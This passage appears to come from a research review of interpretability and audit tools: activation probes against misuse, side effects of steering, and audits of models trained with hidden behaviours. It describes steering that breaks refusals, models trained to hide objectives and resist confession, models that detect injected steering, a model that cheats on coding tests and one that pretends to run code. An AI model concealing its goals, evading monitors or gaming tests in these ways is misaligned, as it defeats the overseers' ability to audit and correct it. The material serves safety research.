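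On a set of earlier jailbreaks, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them caught more attacks than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that two text classifiers made more similar judgements and that combining them helped less.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to guard against cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending Flash only the 8% of cases where the probes were uncertain gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

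Probes that the team had trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because they averaged scores across tokens. If ten tokens each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.005 in a prompt of 10,000. Taking the highest score instead gives 5 in both cases, and probes built on this idea coped better with length. However, Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

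The most recent results come from Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent probe on the company's Beam model, using over a million labelled passages from AI agent sessions. The labels mark which passages are harmful, so the probe can learn to flag a dangerous request without flagging the model's refusal.

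The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, detected 72.7%, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. This comparison favours the probe because it had specialised training, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt. Text classifiers were more accurate than the probe on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. Kimi K3 also raised fewer false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, flagging 0.03% of them, compared with 0.56% for the probe.

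Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Blocking everything the probe flagged would have cut the attackers' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers did not know about the probe, so they could not try to evade it.

These probes work well for deciding whether to stop an exchange, so they suit rules against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The shop's rule needs a different response because the assistant should still recommend something. A probe could trigger a second answer, but it would be simpler to have a program remove weapons from the catalogue before the model sees it.

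Probes also require access to the model's internal values, which a business that rents a closed model usually doesn't have. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to the internal representations of one version of a model. A probe may therefore need retraining when the developer releases an update, while a text classifier can stay in place.

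## Measurements of side effects and of how well interventions hold up

The trials of rule enforcement mainly measured whether a method blocked what it should and left harmless requests alone. A shop that steers its assistant away from weapons would also want to know whether the edit makes the assistant wordier, less careful or easier to persuade to do something dangerous, and whether the edit will still work after the next update. Researchers have begun to measure both side effects and durability, mostly for interventions that add vectors to the residual stream, which is a less targeted edit than changing the queries of a few heads.

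### A matrix of side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, asking for clarification and refusing borderline requests, and measured how steering each one changed the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built each steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and kept it only if it changed its target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors respectively.

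The 96 test prompts included broken code, angry customers and requests that might or might not be harmful. The researchers steered at five strengths and generated four answers per prompt at each. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line to the scores against the steering strength and averaged the slopes over the prompts:

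side effect of i on j = (width of the strength range for i) × (average slope of j's score)

If the intervention strength runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and the score rises by 5 points per unit of strength, the side effect across the full range is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points. That range covers both suppressing and promoting a behaviour, so an operator who only suppresses it would see about half that effect, or 0.1 points.

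The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model volunteer more suggestions. In a small control, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007.

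These side effects all occurred at strengths that Ong and colleagues had limited to keep the text fluent, so a developer who checked only for broken sentences would have missed them.

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix, which is that steering tends to make answers either more elaborate, with examples and next steps, or more terse. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern, and in the two Gemma models it accounted for less than half of the effects on safety-related behaviours. Monitoring answer length would therefore be a poor safety check.

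The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second model ranked the answers in nearly the same order, but when one of the researchers rated a sample blind, the ratings met the team's standard of agreement on only four of 15 behaviours.

### Forecasting side effects

Measuring the matrix took about 128,000 steered answers per model, so a shortcut would be valuable. The usual one is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. In Ong and colleagues' data, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. An engineer therefore can't assume that a vector for avoiding weapons will leave refusals unchanged just because it is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction.

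Part of cosine similarity's failure to predict side effects is unavoidable. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. Any symmetric measure, including cosine similarity, gives the same prediction for both effects, so it must get one of them wrong.

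Ong and colleagues' forecasting method avoids the problem by representing the steered and the measured behaviour differently. The steered behaviour i has its steering vector, v. The measured behaviour j has a probe, r, which reads that behaviour from ordinary text four or five layers later. A matrix W, which the researchers also fitted to ordinary text, estimates what the vector becomes on the way:

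predicted effect of i on j = (W vᵢ)·rⱼ

Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, the steering vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their probes are (1, −1) and (1, 1). Steering towards thoroughness then changes uncertainty by (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1. Steering towards uncertainty changes thoroughness by (0, 1)·(1, −1) = −1. The cosine between the two steering vectors is 0 in both cases.

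The method needs no steered answers and only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

That result is only weak evidence of an improvement over plain cosine similarity, which was right in 66–75% of the cases it flagged. In a matched comparison, the gap between the two methods was not distinguishable from zero. Cosine similarity is symmetric, but it can still do fairly well on average because opposite-signed pairs are a minority. The new method's advantage was clearer in ranking side effects from most negative to most positive. Its rank correlation with the measured effects (1 would be a perfect ranking) was 0.27 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

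The flagged cases also included only about a fifth of the largest effects. The size of a side effect depends mostly on the behaviour measured, because some behaviours shift easily no matter what the engineer steers. A forecast like this could help an operator decide which behaviours to test first, but the operator would still have to test them.

### Harmless aims that weaken refusals

The most worrying side effect is that a model may start to comply with harmful requests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random directions to the residual streams of Llama, Qwen and Falcon models, then gave the models 100 harmful requests. Compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt. The later conference version lowered this range to 1–13% and found that directions for harmless concepts, taken from a sparse autoencoder, were about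 as dangerous as random ones.

A direction that made a model comply with one request often failed on others, so an operator could not simply list the dangerous directions. However, these edits were very strong. In the preprint's larger tests, the added vector was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the average residual-stream vector. Ong and colleagues never went above 0.1 times the average in the Gemma models or 0.8 times in Qwen, and these smaller vectors may be why random directions did so little in their control. The experiments by Korznikov and colleagues show that adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can damage refusals, but not that adding a small one will.

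Steering for a useful purpose can also weaken refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found this effect in Llama and Gemma models with vectors for general compliance or for output in JSON, a standard data format. A shop might want JSON so that its website can read the assistant's recommendations.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as openness and sycophancy. On plain harmful requests, this usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests came with a simple jailbreak, the change often exceeded 30 points, and ranged from a 57-point rise to a 50-point fall. An operator who tested only plain requests would have badly underestimated the risk. One vector that strengthened refusals also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

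Li and colleagues also found that, in five of their six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how it affected jailbreaks. Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found no positive relationship between that similarity and the measured change in refusals.

Li and colleagues counted harmful answers to plainly harmful requests with a jailbreak attached, whereas Ong and colleagues scored the strictness of refusals on a mixture of ordinary and borderline prompts, where there was often little to refuse. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction may therefore be informative about jailbreaks in particular. But when Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along this direction, the changes in harmful answers shrank by only 11–25% on average. If overlap were the whole explanation, the changes should have almost disappeared.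 Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. A large overlap is therefore a good reason to worry about a vector, though a small one doesn't show that the vector is safe.

A more direct approach is to search for the harmful part of the vector instead of assuming where it lies. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* uses optimisation to remove whatever damages safety while keeping the steering effect and limiting false refusals. It found that the harmful part contributed little to the intended effect. The operator would still have to test each model separately, because *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering methods on three models, found that severe damage depended on the combination of method, model and aspect of safety.

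### COAST: the least disruptive edit of a given strength

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposed COAST, a method of calculating the edit that is designed to limit side effects. The engineer sets how closely the steered vector must line up with the steering direction, and COAST searches for the least disruptive vector that meets this requirement.

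The method works with vectors of length 1 and restores the original length afterwards. If h is the original vector, d is the steering direction and α is the required alignment, the new vector x must satisfy d·x = α. Among the vectors that do, COAST looks for the one with the lowest

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ comes from the model's internal values on ordinary text. It penalizes changes more along directions that the model uses heavily.

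For example, let h be (0.6, 0.8, 0), d be (0, 0, 1) and α be 0.6, and suppose that a squared change in the first entry does ten times as much damage as one in either of the other two. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), and the damage is 10 × 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.6², or about 0.53. The vector (0.6, 0.53, 0.6) has the same length and alignment but keeps the first entry unchanged, which lowers the damage to about 0.43. COAST starts from the simple rotation and moves in small steps towards a vector that does less damage.

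Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests, then measured the models' accuracy on six general benchmarks. At the same rate of compliance, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with ordinary vector addition. COAST produced up to 30% more compliance than Angular Steering, a method that rotates the vector within a fixed plane. COAST slowed the models by at most 4%.

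COAST compares less favourably with the simple rotation than with vector addition. Averaged over many strengths, its compliance rate differed from the rotation's by between −0.7 and +2.1 percentage points, and its accuracy by at most 0.3 points in either direction. Most of COAST's advantage over vector addition therefore seems to come from keeping the vector's length fixed, which the rotation also does, and little from the matrix Σ.

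In Qwen2.5-14B, the damage score correlated strongly with lost accuracy across steering strengths and methods. This is weak evidence that the score identifies the less harmful of two equally strong edits, because stronger steering by itself would raise the score and lower accuracy. The experiment also does not show whether COAST protects refusals when steering has another purpose, because the steering here was meant to break them.

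### Different inputs, different models and further training

An average effect can hide large differences between prompts. If an edit raises a score by 1 point on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.6 on the rest, the average change is a rise of 0.2. Li and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that the effects of steering vectors vary greatly between inputs and often generalise poorly to unfamiliar ones. They also cite Braun and colleagues (2025), who link this unreliability to inconsistent examples. For example, if two pairs of prompts give the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), their average is (1, 0), which describes neither pair well.

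The cross-effect matrix has the same weakness. When Ong and colleagues remeasured its entries with different prompts, the results were fairly reproducible, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. But the correlation fell to 0.28 when they looked at how much each effect in Gemma-3-4B differed from its average in each type of conversation. An operator therefore could not rely on the matrix to predict what an edit will do in a specific type of conversation, such as one with an angry customer.

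Steering vectors also lose some of their effect in a different version of the same model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, then moved them between closely related models. They still helped in most cases, but vectors from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B improved the base version only 28% as much as the base version's own vectors did.

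Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether an edit survives when somebody trains the model further for another purpose. They built two edits into the weights of five models. One removed refusals, and the other made answers shorter. They then trained the edited models either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or with a reward model that scored the answers (reinforcement learning), and calculated

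share surviving = (original − after training) / (original − edited)

Each term is a refusal rate or an average answer length. Qwen3-14B refused 99% of harmful requests originally, 12% after the edit and 86% after supervised fine-tuning. The edit lowered the refusal rate by 87 percentage points, and 13 of those points, or 15%, remained after fine-tuning. A share above 100% means that training strengthened the edit's effect, and a negative share means that the model went slightly past its original behaviour.

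| Model | Refusal edit, after example answers | Refusal edit, after reward training | Brevity edit, after example answers | Brevity edit, after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 100% | 118% | 109% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 101% | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15% | 98% | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −4% | 89% | −3% | 96% |

On average, supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect, even though only about one in 1,000 of the example answers was a refusal. Reward training removed 2%. The two procedures used different data and settings, so these results do not show that reward training generally removes less of an edit's effect. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the training pushed against the edited behaviour.

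On average, further training restored only 0.4% of what the researchers had removed from the weights, so the models must have recovered their old behaviour in another way, much as backup heads can restore an answer after an ablation. A developer who inspected the weights after an update would find the edit almost intact and might wrongly assume that it still worked. Glass and colleagues recommend retesting the behaviour after any further training.

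People also try to evade monitors that read internal values, so a detection rate from tests without such attempts is probably too high.

### Models that notice or counteract steering

Audits that change a model's internal values usually rely on the model responding as it normally would, which might not hold if the model can detect the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) told Claude models that "thoughts" might be injected into them, then added a vector for a concept such as "all caps". The models sometimes reported the injection and named the concept before they had written anything that could have revealed it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

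Some open models can also detect when a concept has been injected. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a signal of the injection in the middle layers of a Qwen model that weakened before the output, so a model may carry more information about an edit than its answer shows. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often reported an injection correctly but named the wrong concept, and they never reported one in 80 runs without an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether this is introspection at all, since a model might react to an irregularity in its processing without representing its own state. Either way, this is a problem for auditors, because the edited model might behave differently from the one customers use.

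Training can make models much more reliable at detecting injected concepts. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) found that seven open models detected 0–8% of them before training and 43–96% afterwards. The best model detected 95.5% and named 71.2% correctly. But one trained model, Gemma 2 9B, missed nearly all vectors that pointed in a different direction from those it had trained on. It detected most of those that pointed in a similar direction, even when a different method had produced them.

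Detecting the edits did not help the models resist them. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often after the training than before it, by 4 to 25 percentage points. The training also raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without any steering.

Language models sometimes resist steering without special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and did better. It restarted and improved in 3.8% of steered answers, while four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. It never restarted in this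 way without steering. Telling it to stop if it went off topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

The restarts seem to come mostly from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the beginning of a steered answer, it restarted 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. It is harder to explain how the steered model stayed on topic after restarting, because the steering continued. Giving it some relevant text to continue from accounted for only about half of the improvement.

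Sen Sharma and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B but scored only first tokens, so their results don't show whether the patched model later corrected "peach" to "scooter".

### Applying the results to a few attention heads

Some of these findings do not depend on where the engineer makes the edit. A symmetric measure cannot predict effects of opposite sign, whether the edit is to attention heads or to the residual stream. A model can reread a strange answer whatever caused it, so it should also be able to correct itself after an edit to the heads, although McKenzie and colleagues did not test such edits. The detectors that Rivera and Africa trained are less likely to work on edits to heads, because they depended on the direction of a vector added to the residual stream.

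The sizes of side effects measured for vectors added to the residual stream should not carry over directly to query edits either. Editing a head's query changes only where the head attends, so it cannot introduce a concept absent from the prompt, as adding a vector to the residual stream can. This limits the damage from editing a few heads and makes random query edits unlikely to break refusals as often as random vectors in the residual stream do.

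Small edits can still do harm. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, steering queries badly damaged maths performance by rerouting attention. Goel and colleagues removed a restriction on harmful answers by changing only the queries of some middle-layer heads. An operator who edits filter heads should test refusals as well as ordinary choices unrelated to the rule. The same 79 heads apply whatever criterion the prompt supplies, so an edit meant to stop a model from selecting weapons might also interfere with a request for the cheapest tent.

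An edit to a few heads may be no more durable than the edits that Glass and colleagues tested. Those edits changed many layers and the models still worked around them, and a narrower edit leaves more of the model available to do so. A steering vector added at runtime may also fail because training can change the keys it was meant to match.

COAST's damage formula does have a natural version for queries. If an edit changes a query by Δq, the score of a token with key k changes by Δq·k/√d, where d is now the number of entries in the query. The average squared change over many tokens is

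Δqᵀ K Δq / d

where K is the average of kkᵀ over the keys of ordinary text. An engineer could look for the edit that lowers the scores of weapons by a set amount and keeps this average as small as possible for everything else in the catalogue.

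## Audits of models whose hidden preference is known

An auditor who reads a criterion from a filter head's query needs a way to check the reading. Researchers therefore test audit tools on models they have trained to have a hidden preference or habit.

### Reading a criterion from a query

Sen Sharma and colleagues built a probe from head 19 in layer 35 of Llama-70B, the filter head with the strongest individual effect. For each of 16 classes of object, they recorded the head's query in a prompt that asked for an item of that class. To classify a new object, they took its residual-stream vector h, turned it into a key with the head's own key matrix W, and chose the class whose query matched that key best:

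predicted class = the class c with the largest q_c·(Wh)

Suppose the query for fruit is (2, 0), the query for vehicles is (0, 2) and the peach's key is (1.5, 0.2). The scores are 3 for fruit and 0.4 for vehicles, so the probe classifies the peach as a fruit.

This probe needs only a prompt for each class, rather than the labelled examples an ordinary probe learns from. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested it on 238 objects and describe its performance as strong. But the objects came from the same collection they had used to find the filter heads, so the test gives little evidence of how well the probe would sort job applicants.

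The evidence that filter heads attend to false statements is weaker, because it consists of pictures of a few texts. One text was a short biography of Carl Sagan that credited him with a Pulitzer Prize for "The God Delusion", a book by someone else. Other pictures show the heads attending to negative remarks in reviews when the prompt asked for them. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not count how often the heads missed an error or attended to a true sentence.

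All of these examples used a criterion that the researchers supplied, which an auditor looking for a hidden preference does not have.

One possible solution is to compare the model's query with a bank of known criteria. This is a proposal and not a result. The auditor would record queries for several hundred criteria that might matter, such as "is a man" or "went to a famous university", and average each over different list orders to reduce the position leak. They would then record the query while the model chooses between real applicants, subtract the query for the criterion that the prompt states, and compare what is left with each entry in the bank:

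match with criterion i = cosine similarity of (live query − stated query) and (bank query i)

For example, suppose the stated criterion "is a qualified engineer" has the query (1, 0, 0) and the live query is (1, 0.3, 0). The remainder is (0, 0.3, 0). If the bank's entry for "is a man" is (0, 1, 0), the remainder points in exactly the same direction. The auditor would still have to remove the remainder from the live query and check that the model's choices change.

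The method can test only for criteria that somebody thought to include in the bank. It would also miss a preference that the model applies through match flags, which is a serious gap if the job description comes before the applications.

The subtraction can also remove the evidence of a hidden preference. If the model favours men whenever it looks for an engineer, the query that the auditor records for "is a qualified engineer" already includes that preference. The auditor would need a query that doesn't include it, such as one recorded from the same model before it acquired the preference. Researchers who plant the preference themselves have the earlier model, but an auditor of a commercial model may not.

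### AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) builds on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered what it was doing. People can take part in such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so later researchers used AI agents instead.

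AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one. All are based on Llama-3.3-70B, in which Sen Sharma and colleagues found filter heads, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but behaves normally with everyone else. Most of the behaviours are writing habits rather than choices from a list, so AuditBench only indirectly tests whether a tool could find a selection criterion.

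Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 ordinary conversations and 3,000 that demonstrated the behaviour without describing it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model, called PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour.

At first, the models often confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues used automated attacks to draw out confessions, then had another model rewrite the answers without them. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions and made the models better at hiding the behaviour. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training against confession gives four versions of each, or 56 models in total.

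The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. This standard is generous, since a company that received ten guesses would not know which one was correct. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

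| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format, and may then reveal what it learned to conceal only when answering as an assistant. In the second tool, the model writes the user's next message, which can work for the same reason. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model finish it. These techniques helped only when an auxiliary model generated many varied prompts for them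 and passed all the results to the agent.

The five white-box tools helped most on the models that had learned from synthetic documents and had only imitated the rewritten answers, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models that had learned from transcripts, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models trained with KTO.

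Even the best tool's success rate depended heavily on how the model was trained. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, perhaps because it resembles the way they learned the behaviour. On transcript models trained with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. A company that tested its audit tools only on document-trained models would therefore greatly overestimate how well they work.

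### Activation oracles

A bank of criteria cannot include a preference that nobody thought of. An activation oracle is more flexible because the auditor can ask it open questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English.

The auditor runs the suspect model and records one or more vectors from its residual stream. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each vector, followed by a question such as "What is the model's goal?". In one of the oracle's early layers, a program adds the recorded vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder:

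new h = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

The program scales v to the same length as h before adding it. If v is (3, 4), with length 5, and h has length 10, the program adds (6, 8).

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds of task: answering questions about a system prompt, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after the tokens the vectors came from. None of the training vectors came from a model with a planted secret.

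They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. In another, the model followed coded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did at least as well as the best black-box method.

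These oracles take the residual stream as input, not the queries of attention heads, so an auditor would probably have to train one on queries to have it describe a filter head's criterion.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that in such tests an oracle may reconstruct the text around a vector and answer from that text alone. Suppose an auditor asks why a hiring model preferred one applicant, and the oracle mentions her degree from Oxford. It may have found the criterion the model applied, or it may have recovered the word "Oxford" from her application and made the same guess any reader would. A correct answer is more convincing when the secret appears nowhere in the text, as in the secret-word test, but an applicant's details are always in the text.

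### When a tool finds evidence but the audit still fails

In AuditBench, activation oracles and one form of steering were the most successful white-box tools. In one document-trained model that was sceptical about laws to regulate AI, the agent found this behaviour in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 14 with an oracle. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because the autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and the agent then asked about AI policy. Two black-box tools did slightly better than the oracle, with 15 successes each. No white-box tool helped the agent find the hidden behaviour of the model that praised Anthropic researchers.

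Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that surfaced relevant evidence on their own did not always improve the agent's success rate, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool at all, as in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts. When it could prefill the model's answers, it often began them with words the model would probably have written anyway.

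Tools can also distract an agent. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of those agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

Even accurate evidence may not suggest the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to the cheating. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and did not check for this kind of cheating.

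A bank of selection criteria would face the same difficulty. If the closest match for a hiring model were "plays lacrosse", an agent might ask about sport and never consider that the model was using lacrosse as a sign of social class. Tests of the bank should therefore check whether an agent using it reaches the right conclusion, not only whether the right criterion ranks near the top of a list.

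Badly designed tools may explain some of the poor results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) tested a different form of honesty steering on the document-trained AuditBench models. This steering raised the agent's success rate to 80–90%, compared with about 40% for the original tool on the same models.

Their method changes only the tokens that look dishonest. They first had Llama-3.3-70B give honest and dishonest answers about mistakes that it had supposedly made, then trained a classifier to separate the two. The classifier gives a direction and a boundary along it. In one version, a token whose value ρ falls below the boundary m moves to its mirror image on the other side:

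new value = ρ + 2(m − ρ) = 2m − ρ

With a boundary of 3, a token at 1 moves to 5, and a token at 4 stays there. The original tool added the same vector to every token, including those already on the honest side of the boundary.

Herbster and colleagues matched the best black-box tool with steering, but only on the easier half of AuditBench. They built their steering direction from examples in which a model admits or hides its own failures, which is very close to the disclosure auditors want. Steering with this direction might not reveal a preference that the model does not represent as a failure.

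### How the training affects the audit

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. They assume that methods that work on a planted fault would also work on one that arose by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues doubt this in their own case, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal values, while natural preferences may be more diffuse.

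Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models from an earlier project, Pando. These models followed a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Such a rule is closer to a selection criterion than most of the behaviours in AuditBench. The Pando models had learned to answer with a single word and gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision, so an audit by questioning would fail for a reason unrelated to concealment.

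Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This restored much of the general ability that the original training had damaged. The models whose abilities improved most also tended to become easier to audit with the logit lens, which translates a middle-layer vector into words as if it came from the last layer. Testing a white-box tool on damaged models could therefore make it look less effective than it is.

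Llama-3.1-8B was also trained to have three biases when choosing from several options on medical questions. The biased models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, recommended aggressive treatment when the patient was young, or chose a low dose when the patient was Asian. An agent then audited 163 versions of these models. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

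Without white-box tools, the agent tended to succeed more often on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). Many of these biases were therefore not fully hidden, and the easiest way to find them was to ask the model to write out its reasoning and then read it.

The effect of damage to the model was less consistent than in Pando. Among models with the racial bias, a tool similar to the logit lens recovered more about the bias from those that kept more of their medical knowledge. Among models with the gender bias, it recovered less from those that were better at ordinary conversation. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the damage by assuming that a less damaged model is easier to audit.

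There is also some disagreement about the remedy. Minder and colleagues, who discovered that narrow training leaves readable traces, recommended adding ordinary conversations to the training data. Wang and colleagues found that this made the models' reasoning less natural in every comparison they ran, because the models picked up the style of the added conversations. They recommend DPO, followed by blending the trained weights with the original ones:

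blended weights = (1 − q) × original + q × trained

In one model with the age bias, a blend with q = 0.8 kept the bias about as strong while bringing the model's other behaviour closer to the original.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Some methods do work on faults that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a suspected behaviour by training the model on obvious examples of it while allowing only a small, random share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the tendency should learn it more easily than one that does not. They measure

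recovered share = (behaviour score when a share p of parameters can change) / (score when all can change)

The share of parameters that can change affects how many models learn the behaviour, from none if too few can change to every model if all can.

Kane and colleagues first planted behaviours that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten attempts to elicit these behaviours with prefilling or unusual personas failed to distinguish the affected models from unaffected ones. Limited training distinguished the two models in every pair. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviour. However, the researchers had picked those seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly.

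The next audit examined a natural fault in Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. An earlier search through many prompts had found this fault, but no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the recovered share was 0.64 for pretending to run code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. A similar test distinguished Gemma 3, which expresses distress in long conversations, from two models that do not.

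This is encouraging evidence that results from planted faults can carry over to natural ones. But as with a bank of criteria, the auditor must already suspect the behaviour and have examples of it. The method also does not reveal what triggers the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it would give false positives or false negatives. An auditor could train a hiring model on examples of favouring one university and measure how quickly it learned, but nobody has shown that this works for selection criteria.

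### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

The most direct test of an explanation is whether it predicts what the model will do when something changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to natural behaviour with a system called CHIVE, in which an AI investigator looks through a model's answers for something unexpected, then tries different edits to the prompt to find the cause.

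Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in one of 30. The original names evidently caused the error, since the calculation was the same.

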